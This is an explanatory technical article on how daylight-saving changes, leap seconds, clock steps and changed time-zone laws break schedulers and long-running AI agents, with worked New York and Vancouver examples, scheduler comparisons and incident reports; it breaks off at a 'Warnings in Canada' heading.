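# Clock Changes, Leap Seconds and Date Rollovers as Causes of Failure in Long-Running AI Agents

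## How computers keep time and how schedules depend on it

Computers run many jobs on a schedule, such as nightly backups, monthly invoices and reminders a few minutes before a meeting. A program called the scheduler decides when to start each job by comparing its instructions with a clock. This works as long as the clock advances steadily and the rules for reading it stay the same. Sometimes one of those conditions fails, when, for example, clocks go forward in spring, an administrator corrects a machine that has drifted, a government abolishes summer time, or a counter runs out of digits. A temporal discontinuity is a point where clock readings stop matching steady elapsed time or where the rule that turns readings into dates changes. The year 2000 problem is the best-known example, and smaller ones occur every year.

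People now also hand scheduled work to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail or editing a calendar, and either starts on a schedule or runs for weeks at a time. An agent depends on the clock in more places than a backup script does, because it also reads dates, does arithmetic on them and writes the results into other systems.

### Instants, durations and civil times

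An instant is a single moment, the same everywhere on Earth. A duration is the amount of time between two instants, such as ten seconds. A civil time is the time shown on clocks in a particular place, such as 09:00 on 2 March in New York. Governments set civil time by law as an offset from a world reference time.

That reference is Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which runs at the rate of atomic clocks. Because the Earth turns a little irregularly, timekeepers have occasionally added a leap second, an extra 23:59:60 at the end of a day, to keep UTC within a second of time measured by the Earth's rotation. The practice stops in May 2027, according to Euronews' *World time to drop the leap second from May 2027* (2026).

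Most software stores an instant as Unix time, the number of seconds since midnight UTC on 1 January 1970. The count ignores leap seconds, so every day in Unix time has exactly 86,400 seconds, including the few days that really lasted 86,401. For example, 14:00 UTC on 2 March 2026 is 1,772,460,000. The number doesn't depend on place or time zone, so a program can order any two instants by comparing two integers.

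Converting that number to civil time requires an offset, and offsets cause many of the problems. *Date and Time on the Internet* (Sharma and Bormann, 2024), an internet standard for writing timestamps, distinguishes offsets from time zones. An offset is the difference between local time and UTC at one instant; in New York in winter it is −05:00. A time zone is a set of rules that gives a region's offset at any instant. An offset alone is therefore not enough to calculate "one day later", since the region's offset may have changed by then.

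A program converts an instant *t* to local time by looking up the offset at *t* and adding it. Converting a local time back to an instant is harder, because the local time may match no instant or two. *Working with Time and Timezones* (2025), guidance from W3C, the web's main standards body, gives the example of 2:34 a.m. on 10 March 2024 in Los Angeles, which did not exist because clocks went from 1:59 straight to 3:00. When clocks go back in autumn, every local time in the repeated hour matches two instants.

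Most software looks up the rules in the tz database, a public file maintained through IANA, the organisation that keeps the internet's shared registries. Each zone is named after a place, such as America/New_York. Choosing the right name matters because zones that share a standard time can follow different rules. America/Denver and America/Phoenix are both on mountain time, but only Denver changes its clocks, according to the database's own guide, which Debian distributes. A zone may also change its clocks more than twice a year or switch to new rules. Because many governments change their rules independently, the database has no fixed release cycle. Release 2026f, the latest listed in IANA's *Time Zones*, includes Cuba's decision not to put its clocks back on 1 November 2026. Ordinary users get these updates through the vendors of their software and operating systems, so two computers can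 easily have different releases.

### The clocks an operating system offers

A computer has more than one clock, and their readings differ by design. Arch Linux's *clock_getres(2)* manual page describes about a dozen, three of which matter for schedules.

CLOCK_REALTIME is the wall clock, the computer's record of the current date and time. An administrator can set it forwards or backwards, and a sudden correction like this is called a clock step. Software that follows a time server can also correct the clock gradually, by running it slightly fast or slow until the error is gone. The wall clock includes time the machine spends asleep, so it is correct or nearly correct on waking.

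On Linux, CLOCK_MONOTONIC counts the seconds since the machine started, excluding time spent suspended. It carries no date and never moves backwards. A clock step does not affect it, but gradual corrections slightly change its speed. CLOCK_BOOTTIME is the same counter with suspended time included. In the manual's sample output, CLOCK_MONOTONIC is at 14 hours 33 minutes and CLOCK_BOOTTIME is at 20 hours 11 minutes, so that machine had been suspended for more than five and a half hours.

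A wall clock is unreliable for measuring elapsed time because it can be reset during the measurement. *Monotonic Elapsed Time Measurements in Go* (Cox, 2017) gives the example of a wristwatch that is 44 seconds ahead of a computer. If its owner sets it back 44 seconds while timing a 10-second event, subtracting the start reading from the end reading gives −34 seconds, as if the event had finished before it began.

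The difference between two wall-clock readings equals the true duration plus any change in the clock's error between them. A constant error cancels out, so a watch that is always 44 seconds fast still measures durations correctly. If someone sets the clock back by more than the time that has really passed, the result is negative. A forward step makes a short task look long, which can trigger a time limit that the task never reached. Computers have often handled a leap second as a small backward step, repeating 23:59:59 because they cannot represent 23:59:60. A program might then read 23:59:59.995 and, ten milliseconds later, 23:59:59.005, and calculate a duration of −990 milliseconds.

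Cox's rule is that a program should use the wall clock to tell the time and the monotonic clock to measure durations. Programmers easily break this rule because the wall clock also measures durations correctly on almost every day of the year. Cox surveyed existing Go code and found that about 30% of the places where programs read the current time were measuring a duration, at a point when Go gave them only the wall clock. Cox also argued that these failures are worse than random ones because a leap second reaches every machine at the same moment, so all copies of a program, including the spares, fail together.

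The rule has a limit for software that runs for months. The Linux monotonic clock restarts at every boot, so a reading saved before a reboot is useless afterward. To work out how long ago it last ran, the software must then rely on the wall clock, which may have been stepped in the meantime.

### Three kinds of schedule

A schedule can specify an interval (every N seconds), a fixed UTC time (14:00 UTC each day) or a local time (09:00 in New York). The three may start a job at exactly the same moments for months, but clock changes and other discontinuities affect each one differently, so their start times diverge.

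An interval schedule uses no date or time zone, so clock changes do not affect the spacing of its runs. They do shift the runs relative to the working day. For example, a job that runs every 86,400 seconds and starts at 09:00 in New York in February will start at 10:00 in April. Sleep affects interval and calendar timers differently in systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on many Linux systems. According to its manual, interval timers use the monotonic clock by default and generally pause while the machine sleeps, whereas calendar timers use the wall clock. If a laptop sleeps for eight hours, a 24-hour interval timer will fire 32 hours after its last run. A calendar timer that came due during the sleep fires once on waking, even if it came due several times.

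A job scheduled for a fixed UTC time depends on a correct wall clock but not on time zone rules. This suits events that aren't tied to local time, such as collecting a data file that a server publishes at midnight UTC.

A local-time schedule needs the wall clock, the time zone rules and a decision about whose local time governs. Microsoft's *Time Zones and Daylight Saving Time* gives the example of a conference call at 10:00 in Seattle, with one participant in New York and another in Arizona, which does not change its clocks. The New York participant joins at 13:00 all year, while the Arizona participant joins at 11:00 in winter and 10:00 in summer. That shift is correct because the call is scheduled in Seattle time. The runs of such a schedule are also unevenly spaced, because the day clocks go forward has 23 hours and the day they go back has 25.

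Most scheduling errors of this type come from storing one kind of schedule when the user meant another.

### A weekly meeting that moves by an hour

*How Temporal Cortex Handles DST Transitions (So Your Agent Doesn't Have To)*, a blog post by Lui for a vendor of calendar tools for AI agents, gives the example of a meeting held at 09:00 every Monday in New York, starting on 2 March 2026. Anyone can check the arithmetic.

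On 2 March New York is five hours behind UTC, so the meeting starts at 14:00 UTC, or 1,772,460,000 in Unix time. A program may calculate the time of the next meeting by adding a week of seconds, 7 × 86,400 = 604,800. That gives 1,773,064,800, which is 14:00 UTC on Monday 9 March. But clocks in New York went forward on Sunday 8 March, which put the city four hours behind UTC, so the calendar shows the meeting at 10:00 instead of 9:00.

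The correct method adds seven days to the civil date, keeping "09:00" and "America/New_York", and looks up the offset for 9 March (−04:00) before converting to UTC. This gives 13:00 UTC, or Unix timestamp 1,773,061,200. The two meetings are 167 hours apart, not 168.

If nobody notices, the wrong version stays an hour late every Monday until clocks go back on 1 November and it becomes right again. As Lui remarks, the event looks correct on the day of booking, and by the time the error shows, the user may have forgotten that an agent made the booking. The remedy is to keep the time zone in the calendar entry instead of converting the time to UTC. *iCalendar Timezone Problems and Recommendations*, published in 2006 by CalConnect, an industry consortium for calendar software, already cited recurring events on both sides of a clock change as a reason to do this.

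### Five kinds of discontinuity

The hour that New York lost on 8 March is one of five kinds of break.

| Discontinuity | What happens | Example | Schedules at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped or repeated local hour | A local time never occurs, or occurs twice | In New York, 02:30 on 8 March 2026 never occurred; 01:30 on 1 November 2026 occurred twice | Local time |
| Changed zone rule | The offset for a future date is no longer the one that software expected | Cuba's cancelled clock change of 1 November 2026 | Local time, and any UTC instant worked out from one in advance |
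| Clock step | The wall clock jumps forwards or backwards | An administrator sets back a clock that is 44 seconds fast | UTC instant and local time; also any duration taken from the wall clock |
| Suspended machine | The monotonic clock stops, and no job starts until the machine wakes | A laptop closed overnight | All three |
| Rollover | A stored date or counter passes its largest value | Unix time in 32 bits, at 03:14:08 UTC on 19 January 2038 | Any that rely on the counter |

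These events differ in how much warning they give. Next year's skipped and repeated hours are already known, unless the law changes, and the time of the 2038 rollover has been known to the second for decades. A government may announce a change to a time zone rule years ahead or only days ahead. Clock steps and suspensions usually come without warning, although systemd has an option that starts a job whenever the wall clock jumps relative to the monotonic clock.

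### The layers of a scheduled agent

A scheduled agent relies on at least four components, and each may use a different time. The scheduler starts the run, using its own clock and a configured time zone. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, supplies the model's context, runs its tools and restarts it after a failure, often on a server whose local time is set to UTC. The model makes decisions based mostly on the text that the harness supplies. Other companies run the outside services, such as calendars, mail systems and payment systems, with their own clocks and time zone rules.

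The layers can disagree even if every clock is accurate. Sharma and Bormann warn that the sender and receiver of a timestamp may apply time zone updates at different times, so one may convert a future meeting under the old law and the other under the new. W3C notes that Microsoft Windows uses its own zone data and names. According to Lui, when a clock change skips 02:30, some calendar services silently move a 02:30 booking to 03:30, and others reject it.

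Suppose an agent prepares notes for a Monday meeting. On 9 March the scheduler, set to New York time, correctly starts it at 08:45, and the harness correctly stamps the run 12:45 UTC. But the agent's saved notes from the previous week list the meeting at 14:00 UTC, so the model would calculate that it has an hour and a quarter to finish. The calendar service lists the meeting at 13:00 UTC, fifteen minutes away.

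## Skipped and repeated hours when clocks change

The Monday meeting in New York moved because of bad arithmetic, but its correct time, 09:00 on 9 March, occurred exactly once. A job set for the middle of the night can be harder to schedule because clocks usually change then, so its start time may be skipped or occur twice.

### Two nightly jobs in New York

Suppose a server in New York has two daily jobs, one at 01:30 and one at 02:30. On 8 March 2026, at 07:00 UTC, clocks went from 01:59 to 03:00. The 01:30 job ran as usual, but 02:30 did not occur that day. On 1 November, at 06:00 UTC, clocks went back from 02:00 to 01:00, so 01:30 occurred twice, at 05:30 and 06:30 UTC. 02:30 occurred once, at 07:30 UTC.

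The simplest kind of scheduler checks the local time every minute and starts any job set for that time. On 8 March the clocks skipped 02:30, so the 02:30 job did not run, and 47 hours passed between its runs on 7 and 9 March. On 1 November the 01:30 job ran twice, an hour apart.

Another simple design, the interval schedule, adds 24 hours to the time of the last run. It never loses or repeats a run, but its local time shifts by an hour when clocks change. Daily events in the website software WordPress have this problem. In a ticket on the WordPress developers' site, one contributor complained that automatic update checks had moved from their chosen time of 7 o'clock to 6 o'clock.

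### What 02:30 could mean when it does not exist

iCalendar (RFC 5545), the internet standard for exchanging calendar events, has a rule for both cases. If a local time does not exist, a program should use the offset that applied before the change. For 8 March that means reading 02:30 at −05:00, which is 07:30 UTC, when New York's clocks showed 03:30. If a local time occurs twice, the program should take the first. The standard is less clear about repeating events. One passage applies the same rule to them, but under another, programs must drop any occurrence that falls on a non-existent local time. Two calendar programs can therefore both follow the standard and disagree about whether a nightly 02:30 event took place on 8 March.

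Temporal, the newer date and time interface in JavaScript, gives programmers four settings for converting a missing or repeated local time to an instant. "Later" turns 02:30 on 8 March into 03:30. "Earlier" turns it into 01:30, because the program applies the summer offset of −04:00 and gets 06:30 UTC, which is before the clocks change. For 01:30 on 1 November, "later" picks the second occurrence and "earlier" picks the first. The default, "compatible", takes the later instant for a missing time and the earlier one for a repeated time, which matches iCalendar's basic rule. With "reject", the conversion fails with an error in both cases, and the programmer has to handle it.

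A scheduler has one more option, which is to leave the job out that day.

### What real schedulers do

Cron, the traditional scheduler on Unix-like systems, describes a daily 02:30 job as `30 2 * * *`. The fields are minute, hour, day of the month, month and weekday, and an asterisk means "any". Debian Linux has patched its version of cron to handle clock changes. *How Debian Cron Handles DST Transitions*, from the monitoring service Healthchecks.io, describes a test of the patch on an emulated machine with a sped-up clock, set to Dublin time. On 28 March 2021, when clocks went forward from 01:00 to 02:00, a daily 01:30 job ran at 02:00. On 31 October, when 01:30 came twice, the job ran only the first time.

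According to Debian's manual, this handling applies only when the clock changes by less than three hours. Cron treats a larger change as a correction and follows the new time. The handling also covers only jobs set for a particular time. In practice, cron checks whether the minute or hour field begins with an asterisk. Both `* 1 * * *` and `0-59 1 * * *` mean every minute from 01:00 to 01:59, but cron treats only the second as a fixed-time job. When the test clock skipped that hour, the second job's runs bunched up at 02:00. If each run had started an agent, dozens would have started together.

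Red Hat's *How are cron jobs affected when a Daylight Savings change occurs* quotes a very similar three-hour rule from the manual for its own cron. Oracle's scheduler also runs the job late, but at a different time. Oracle's *Handling Daylight Savings* uses the example of Chicago, where clocks went forward on 10 March 2024. The 02:30 task ran at 03:30, and the 02:00 task ran at 03:00, together with the task scheduled for 03:00. Jobs spaced so that one finishes before the next begins can therefore overlap that night.

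Other schedulers skip the run. *Timezones & DST*, a documentation page for the JavaScript scheduling library node-cron, uses the 02:30 New York job as its example. The library skips that day and runs the job the next night. *Timezones & DST* explains that the user chose 02:30 on purpose and would be surprised by a run at 03:00. The software vendor SafetyChain announced in its *Daylight Saving Time Update* that its task triggers would also skip the missing hour, because clock changes had caused trouble for scheduled tasks in the past.

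Whether a skipped job is worth running late depends on the job. Gieben reported in *daylight saving time messes up cron* that an Ubuntu machine made no backups on the night clocks went forward, because all of them were scheduled between 2 and 3 o'clock. A backup at 03:00 would have been fine. A late run is less useful for a job that has to finish before something else starts at 03:00.

In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, it can be hard to find out how the scheduler, CronJob, will handle a clock change. Kubernetes' documentation page *CronJob* explains how to give a schedule a time zone and warns that the system may occasionally create two jobs or none, but it does not mention clock changes. Kubernetes' *KEP-3140*, the design document for the time zone setting, does not mention them either, although it lists an outdated time zone database as a risk. The behavior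 depends on robfig/cron, the Go library that Kubernetes uses to read schedules. In *Don't skip crons when time jumps forward due to DST*, rdingwall (2025) reported that the bank Monzo lost a 2:00 a.m. Pacific time job on 9 March 2025 and traced the loss to that library, which skips jobs scheduled in the missing hour. A CronJob set for 02:30 in New York therefore probably did not run on 8 March 2026. In December 2025 the maintainer of a separate version of the library announced that this version now runs such jobs right after the change.

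When clocks go back in autumn, jobs that run several times an hour can pause for an extra hour. Qlik, which makes data analysis software, gives the example in *Troubleshooting* of a task that runs every 20 minutes. After the 01:40 run, the scheduler sets the next one for 02:00. The clock then goes back to 01:00, so the task waits 80 minutes instead of 20. Quartz, a scheduling library for Java, can do the same with schedules in cron format, according to Ping Identity's *Schedules and daylight savings time*. A service that continuously copies account changes from one system to another would then go an hour without updates. In *Missing Cron Execution during DST change*, ishan393 reported a similar failure in a JavaScript library, where a half-hourly job missed two runs when clocks went back in Melbourne on 7 April 2024. In the emulator test, however, Debian's cron ran its half-past-every-hour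 job during both passes through the repeated hour.

The table applies the documented behaviour to the two New York jobs and to a job that runs every 20 minutes.

| Scheduler | 02:30 on 8 March | 01:30 on 1 November | Every 20 minutes, in the repeated hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's cron | Runs at 03:00 | Runs once, the first time | Keeps running |
| node-cron | Does not run | Runs once, the first time | Pauses |
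| Oracle | Runs at 03:30 | Runs once, the first time | Not documented |
| Kubernetes CronJob | Probably does not run | Not documented | Not documented |
| Quartz, according to Ping Identity | May not run | Not documented | Pauses |

Scheduler documentation is not always reliable. Ferguson (2014), in *cron fails to run job scheduled during change to summer time*, reported that a 02:50 job on the operating system NetBSD had run every night for eight months and then did not run on 9 March 2014. The manual had the usual statement that skipped jobs run immediately, but Ferguson could find no code that seemed to do this. On the related system FreeBSD, Unglaub (2012), in *Contradicting information in crontab(5) and cron(8) about DST*, pointed out that two manual pages for the same program disagreed. According to Red Hat's *cron skips jobs on first day of DST*, its developers responded to an early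 complaint by adding a warning to the manual in April 1999 that cron would not run jobs at times that do not exist. In 2002 a user found that the manual for a newer release did not mention daylight saving time.

The evidence on systemd is thinner. Its calendar timers follow the wall clock, so clock changes can affect them. In the *shepherd docs* of the operating system Guix, a user asking whether Guix's own timers were safe called systemd's "a minefield" and mentioned spurious triggers. That is one person's recollection, so it would be worth testing a systemd timer before relying on it during skipped or repeated hours.

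### The Claude Desktop failure of 8 March 2026

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, can start AI agents on a schedule through Claude Code, which is mainly for programming, and Claude Cowork, which is for general work. According to Anthropic's *Desktop scheduled tasks*, local tasks can directly access the user's files and tools, and they start only while the app is open and the computer is awake.

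Clocks changed at 07:00 UTC in New York and at 10:00 UTC in Los Angeles. At 17:57 UTC, just before 2 p.m. in New York, Anthropic posted in *Claude Desktop app unresponsive* (2026) that it was investigating a problem and had disabled scheduled tasks for Cowork and Claude Code on the desktop. At 18:27 it had identified the problem and was preparing a fix. At 19:42 it gave the cause and released the fix.

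The app had gone into an infinite loop because it could not resolve tasks scheduled during the skipped hour. Anthropic told users to install version 1.1.5749. Those who could not update right away could switch temporarily to a time zone without daylight saving time, which worked because every local time exists in such a zone. Anthropic was also working on a fix on its own servers.

The whole app stopped responding, even for work unrelated to schedules, whereas a missed 02:30 task alone would have been a small loss. Anthropic described the affected people as users with scheduled tasks in time zones where the clocks had just changed. It is not clear whether the failure required a task set specifically for the missing hour, since an hourly task would also have had a run due then.

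The second is that users still needed the fix at 19:42 UTC, many hours after the skipped hour had passed everywhere in the United States. A scheduler that only looked ahead from Sunday afternoon would not have met another skipped hour until the following March. The app was probably also looking back for runs it had missed while it was closed or the computer was asleep, but this is a guess because Anthropic has not published the code.

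### How a search for the next run can fail to end

The following pseudocode shows how this type of loop can arise. It is an illustration and not Anthropic's code.

```
function next_run(job, start, zone):
    t = start                        # 01:58 on 8 March, local time
    while t does not match job:      # the job is set for 02:30
        t = t + 1 minute             # 01:59, then 02:00
        if t does not exist in zone:
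            t = t - 1 hour           # 02:00 becomes 01:00
    return t
```

The search goes from 01:58 to 01:59 and then to 02:00, which does not exist that day, so the program moves it back to 01:00. It then repeats the same hour indefinitely and never reaches 02:30. This error tends to happen inside a date library, which turns a nonexistent time into a nearby valid one without raising an error.

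This has happened in node-schedule, another JavaScript scheduling library. Lightrun's *Infinite loop due to clock changes (daylight savings time)* reproduces a report by a British developer whose service had gone down two years running when clocks went forward. The library searched for the next run minute by minute. After 00:59 it jumped back to 00:00, because 01:00 did not exist that night. The developer listed several similar earlier reports. Maintainers had apparently fixed the bug each time, but it came back in the next version.

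The report describes a second form of the bug that would be worse for agents. The library runs a job at 00:00, calculates that the next run is also at 00:00, and runs the job again, over and over. Repeating a log-cleaning script wastes some computing time, but each time an agent's job repeats, it could send another message or pay for another model run. Another developer found that a job set for 03:30 on Sundays caused a loop a week before the clocks changed, because the library was already searching for the following Sunday's run. Quest, a software vendor, says one of its schedulers also got stuck in an infinite loop around the clock change of March 2022.

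A safer search steps through instants in UTC and converts each one to local time before comparing it with the schedule. From 06:59 UTC, which is 01:59 in New York, it moves to 07:00 UTC, which is 03:00. It then finds the next 02:30 at 06:30 UTC on 9 March. UTC doesn't go backwards at a clock change, so the search cannot return to a time it has already checked. node-cron similarly guarantees that the next run is always later than the present instant. A limit on the number of steps is also useful, because a program that reaches it can report an error for that one job and carry on with the others.

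### Other reports from people who run agents

Two more reports look related to clock changes, but neither proves that a clock change was the cause.

Latent Operator's *When Your Agent's Alarm Clock Breaks* is an undated account by someone who runs an agent on a home server. Shortly after clocks went forward, a morning briefing and two news digests, all set to US Central time, started at 10 p.m. on a Monday instead of the next morning. The process had not restarted, and the stored time for the next run was correct (7 a.m.). When the operator then restarted the system, a separate bug made it run everything in the queue, so the briefing came twice.

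The operator concluded that the scheduler mishandled the first change of UTC date after a clock change, but the times in the account do not support this. In summer, midnight UTC is 7 p.m. Central time, and 10 p.m. is three hours later. The operator attributes the difference partly to delays in the scheduler, but the same scheduler was checking an inbox every 15 minutes without trouble. The first change of UTC date had also already happened on Sunday evening. The logs suggest that the scheduler started jobs that were not due, for an unknown reason. The operator reports filing a GitHub issue but identifies neither the issue nor the framework, so readers cannot check the diagnosis against a maintainer's answer.

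The other report comes from a user of Cursor, a programming tool that can run agents on a schedule. In *Scheduled automation ran twice*, the user describes an automation set for 7 a.m. that ran at both 6 and 7 a.m., and another set for 8 a.m. that ran at both 7 and 8 a.m. Two copies of a schedule with offsets an hour apart might cause this. But the user had created the automations only the night before, and nobody in the discussion mentions a clock change. A staff member called it a known problem with time zones in the cron schedule, suggested that a software deployment might have coincided with it, and advised recreating the automations. The report is good evidence that scheduled agents do run twice, but it gives little evidence about the cause.

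### Scheduling everything in UTC

The usual advice is to schedule jobs in UTC, which *How Debian Cron Handles DST Transitions*, Qlik and node-cron all suggest. UTC has no summer time, so no start time is missing or repeated, and a daily job always runs 24 hours after the last one. Scheduling in UTC therefore prevents every failure in this section caused by the skipped or repeated hour itself.

A weaker version keeps local time but avoids the hours that clock changes can skip or repeat. End Point Dev's *Avoid 2:00 and 3:00 am cron jobs* (2013) recommends not scheduling anything for 2:00 or 3:00 on Sunday mornings, server time. In New York this protects the 02:30 job but not the 01:30 one, whose hour repeats in November. The affected hours also differ from place to place. Dublin's missing hour begins at 01:00 and Havana's at midnight, and on Lord Howe Island in Australia clocks move by only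 30 minutes.

Scheduling in UTC prevents problems with a nightly job on one or two nights a year, but people live by local time. A 09:00 briefing in New York, stored in UTC in January, would have arrived an hour late, like the Monday meeting, on all 238 days of summer time in 2026.

After the misfire, Latent Operator chose to correct the schedule by hand twice a year. That is reasonable for a few jobs on a home server, but not for a service with many users or an agent that creates its own schedules and leaves nobody with a list of them. In *AEM Cloud Sling Job cron time for locations that follow daylight saving*, dinesh_a asked how to keep a job at 10 a.m. Pacific time on an Adobe cloud service that accepts only UTC. The code in the discussion converts 10:00 to UTC when the job is set up, so after the next clock change the job runs an hour off until something sets it up again.

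The advice is probably popular partly because it resembles a sound rule. Programs should store past events in UTC, because the offsets for those events are already settled. Parenti (2026), on the tz database mailing list, agreed but warned against doing the same for future events, especially in calendars, because local timekeeping rules may change.

Backups, log cleaning and data transfers between servers can run in UTC, but anything a person expects at a certain hour needs a local time and a named zone, and preferably a start time outside the hours when clocks change. A scheduler that accepts a zone may still ignore it. In the agent framework PicoClaw, a bug made the scheduler read every cron schedule as UTC, whatever zone the user had set, so a job for 09:00 in New York would have run at 05:00 in summer. In March 2026 the developer Alix-007 withdrew a proposed fix because other fixes were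 already waiting for review.

### How far the hazard reaches agents

Most scheduled agents, such as those that send morning briefings, check inboxes during the working day or write weekly reports on Fridays, never have a run due in a skipped or repeated hour. A daily agent set for 02:30 in New York can lose one run a year, and one set for 01:30 can gain one. Agents that run around the clock go through both the skipped and the repeated hour, and some schedulers will pause them for an hour in autumn.

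A fault in the scheduler itself can have much wider effects, as users of Claude Desktop found. Agent products seem fairly exposed to this because many follow local time by default. Claude Code's `/loop` command, for example, uses cron expressions and the local time zone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks*. Local time is the right default for people who type "remind me at 3 PM", but a bug in handling clock changes can then affect users across a whole country on the same day.

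Different parts of one product may also use different default time zones. According to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs*, the agent framework runs a repeating job in the host computer's time zone unless the user sets another, but treats a one-off reminder written without a zone as UTC. If an agent in New York wrote 09:00 for both in July, the reminder would go off at 05:00 local time.

An extra run can do more harm with an agent than with an ordinary script. End Point Dev remarked that one set of misbehaving cron jobs did no serious harm only because the tasks were not capable of it. Rotating a log file twice is harmless, but an agent that answers customers or pays invoices may repeat real actions. It may not know it has already done the work, because a scheduled agent often starts each run with no memory except the notes its harness has saved. Those notes can mislead it in the repeated hour. Suppose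 the first 01:30 run on 1 November finished at 01:50 and saved a note with that time but no UTC offset. The second run would start at 01:30 and find a note dated twenty minutes in the future. With offsets, the note would read 01:50−04:00 and the second run's start time would be 01:30−05:00, which is forty minutes later.

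## Time-zone rules that change after a schedule is stored

An agent may book an appointment in February for November, and the government may change the region's clock rules before the appointment. The agent's calculation was right when it booked but now gives the wrong hour, which is why Parenti warned against storing future events in UTC. At least six places changed their rules in 2026 in ways that could cause this error.

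### The changes of 2026 and the notice each gave

The Government of British Columbia decided that the clock change of 8 March would be the province's last. Most of British Columbia now stays seven hours behind UTC all year, instead of returning to eight on 1 November. According to *Google Calendar Warns B.C. Users as Clocks Stay Put November 1* (Quintet, 2026), the premier announced this on 2 March, so people had eight months to prepare.

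Alberta made a similar change, which became law on 18 June. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported that Morocco made the opposite change, returning to Greenwich time on 20 September after eight years an hour ahead of it.

The Northwest Territories did not bring a 2021 Act into force until 21 August, through an order dated the day before (Northwest Territories Gazette, 2026). Clocks there were unaffected until 1 November. On 17 September, Manitoba's premier announced the end of clock changes, as Bickis (2026) reported in *Manitoba ends twice-yearly clock changes, going all year round on daylight time*.

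Cuba gave the least warning. *Por la crisis, Cuba mantiene el horario de verano durante el invierno* (Pradas, 2026) reports that two ministries announced on Saturday 24 October that clocks would not go back eight days later. The government wanted to avoid an extra 126 megawatts of evening demand during a severe power shortage, and it will keep summer time until 7 November 2027, according to Cuba.cu's *Cuba mantendrá horario de verano hasta noviembre de 2027* (2026).

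| Place | Offset now | Decision | First effect on clocks | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia (most of it) | −07:00 | Announced 2 March | 1 November | 8 months |
| Alberta | −06:00 | In law 18 June | 1 November | At least 4½ months |
| Morocco | +00:00 | In the tz database 8 July | 20 September | At least 10 weeks |
| Northwest Territories | −06:00 | Order of 20 August | 1 November | At least 10 weeks |
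| Manitoba | −05:00 | Announced 17 September | 1 November | 6 weeks |
| Cuba | −04:00 until November 2027 | Announced 24 October | 1 November | 8 days |

### How a new law reaches a running program

The maintainers of the tz database have to learn of a new law and publish a release. Operating systems, programming languages and databases then include that release in their own packages. Whoever runs the program has to install the new package, which on many servers means rebuilding a container image, and then restart the program. A delay at any step leaves the program using the old rule.

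The maintainers of the tz database sometimes delay an update on purpose. Lee (2026), in *B.C. Permanent Daylight Savings*, asked the tz mailing list on 1 April whether the database would follow British Columbia's move to permanent daylight time. Parenti replied that the change was ready but that it was prudent to hold it for a few weeks, because border areas such as Cranbrook might make their own decisions, other governments might join in, and no clock would read differently before November. Release 2026b came out on 22 April, 44 days after the change became law.

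The tz maintainers also wait for official texts. According to a 7 July message on the tz mailing list (2026), they had hoped the Northwest Territories would publish its change in the June Gazette, so that one release could cover that change and Alberta's, but the June issue had not yet appeared. The next day, IANA (2026) published release 2026c with the new rules for Alberta and Morocco. It included the Northwest Territories rule only as a comment, which software ignores.

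Some packages follow a release quickly. Developers of the FreeBSD operating system copied 2026b into their main branch on 23 April (Paeps, 2026, *Import tzdata 2026b*). Ubuntu shipped the rules for Alberta and Morocco in August, about a month after 2026c. But one machine may hold several copies of the rules. The database system PostgreSQL has its own, which Lane (2026) updated separately in *Update time zone data files to tzdata release 2026c*. On recent versions of Ubuntu, programs that use ICU, a library for regional formats, depend on a separate package (Sneddon, 2026, *Ubuntu refreshes time zone data for Canadian clock changes*).

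Large business software can lag much further. In Lee's thread, someone from the University of British Columbia asked about Workday, whose vendor had indicated that its application would be fine once IANA made the change. Paul Eggert, who maintains the database, replied that OpenJDK, the free version of Java, had the new rules by 30 April. But Workday uses a different version, Azul Prime, and Eggert estimated from past practice that British Columbia's fixes would reach it around March 2027. He expected glitches from November, almost certainly in how Workday displayed British Columbia times and possibly in the offsets themselves. He made this forecast in July, and Workday may have moved faster.

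A container image is a frozen copy of a program and the files it needs, often including the tz database. Updating the server that runs the container does not change those files. If an operator builds an image in March and starts it in November, the program uses the March rules, and restarting it loads the same file. The operator has to rebuild the image with a newer package. Some programs have the time zone rules compiled into them and also need to be rebuilt.

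Restarting matters because many programs read a time zone's rules once and keep them in memory. For example, a Python process that loaded America/Vancouver before an update will normally keep using the old rules after the new file is on disk. This rarely affects software that restarts every week, but an agent that runs for months without a restart may never read the new file.

### Why the database dates two changes late

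British Columbia's change took legal effect on 9 March, but IANA's *2026b release of tz code and data available* (2026) dates it to 02:00 on 1 November. Release 2026c does the same for Alberta, whose change became law on 18 June.

Clock readings are the same either way, because Vancouver was already seven hours behind UTC on summer time and the new law made that offset permanent. Only the label changes, since the database calls −07:00 "daylight time" until November and "standard time" afterward.

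The label affects other software, including CLDR, a widely used collection of regional names and formats that supplies the time-zone names programs display. According to the thread, CLDR 48.1 and earlier could not handle British Columbia having a standard time seven hours behind UTC instead of eight. The maintainers chose the November date as a temporary workaround to give developers time to adapt. In July Robert Bastian pointed out that version 48.2 had fixed the problem in March, but many systems had not installed it. James Bellaire added that the fix worked by setting the two offsets in CLDR itself, so CLDR would need another correction in the autumn. The workaround stayed in 2026c.

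A program that looks up only the offset gets the right answer throughout, but one that assumes Vancouver is always at −08:00 in winter does not. Florian Weimer of Red Hat warned of a related problem, in which software shifts a time by an hour after a user enters it and marks it as "not daylight time".

### A 09:00 appointment in Vancouver

Suppose an agent booked a 09:00 clinic appointment in Vancouver in February 2026 for 10 November and stored only the UTC time. Under the rule at the time, Vancouver would be eight hours behind UTC on that date, so the agent stored 17:00 UTC. The rule has since changed, and Vancouver will be seven hours behind in November, so a program with current rules shows the appointment at 10:00. The clinic still expects the patient at 09:00, which is 16:00 UTC. If the agent sends a reminder one hour before the stored time, the reminder arrives just as the appointment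 starts.

A phone with the old time-zone rules makes the error harder to notice. It shows the appointment at 09:00, as agreed, but its clock is an hour slow, so a patient who relies on it arrives an hour late.

In Morocco the error goes the other way. An agent that booked 09:00 in Casablanca for the same day under the old rule would have stored 08:00 UTC, which is now 08:00 local time, an hour early.

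Winslett (2026) works through a similar booking in *British Columbia, Time Zones, and Postgres* and points out that once someone updates the time zone rules, new bookings use −07:00 while older ones still reflect −08:00. The two kinds look the same in a column of UTC times, so the owner has to search the logs to find out which bookings came before the update. Repair is easier if nobody has updated the rules, because all the bookings used the same rule.

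A display of 10:00 can be correct. If someone in Seattle scheduled a call for 09:00 Seattle time that day, it begins at 10:00 in Vancouver, because Seattle put its clocks back on 1 November.

### Warnings in Canada

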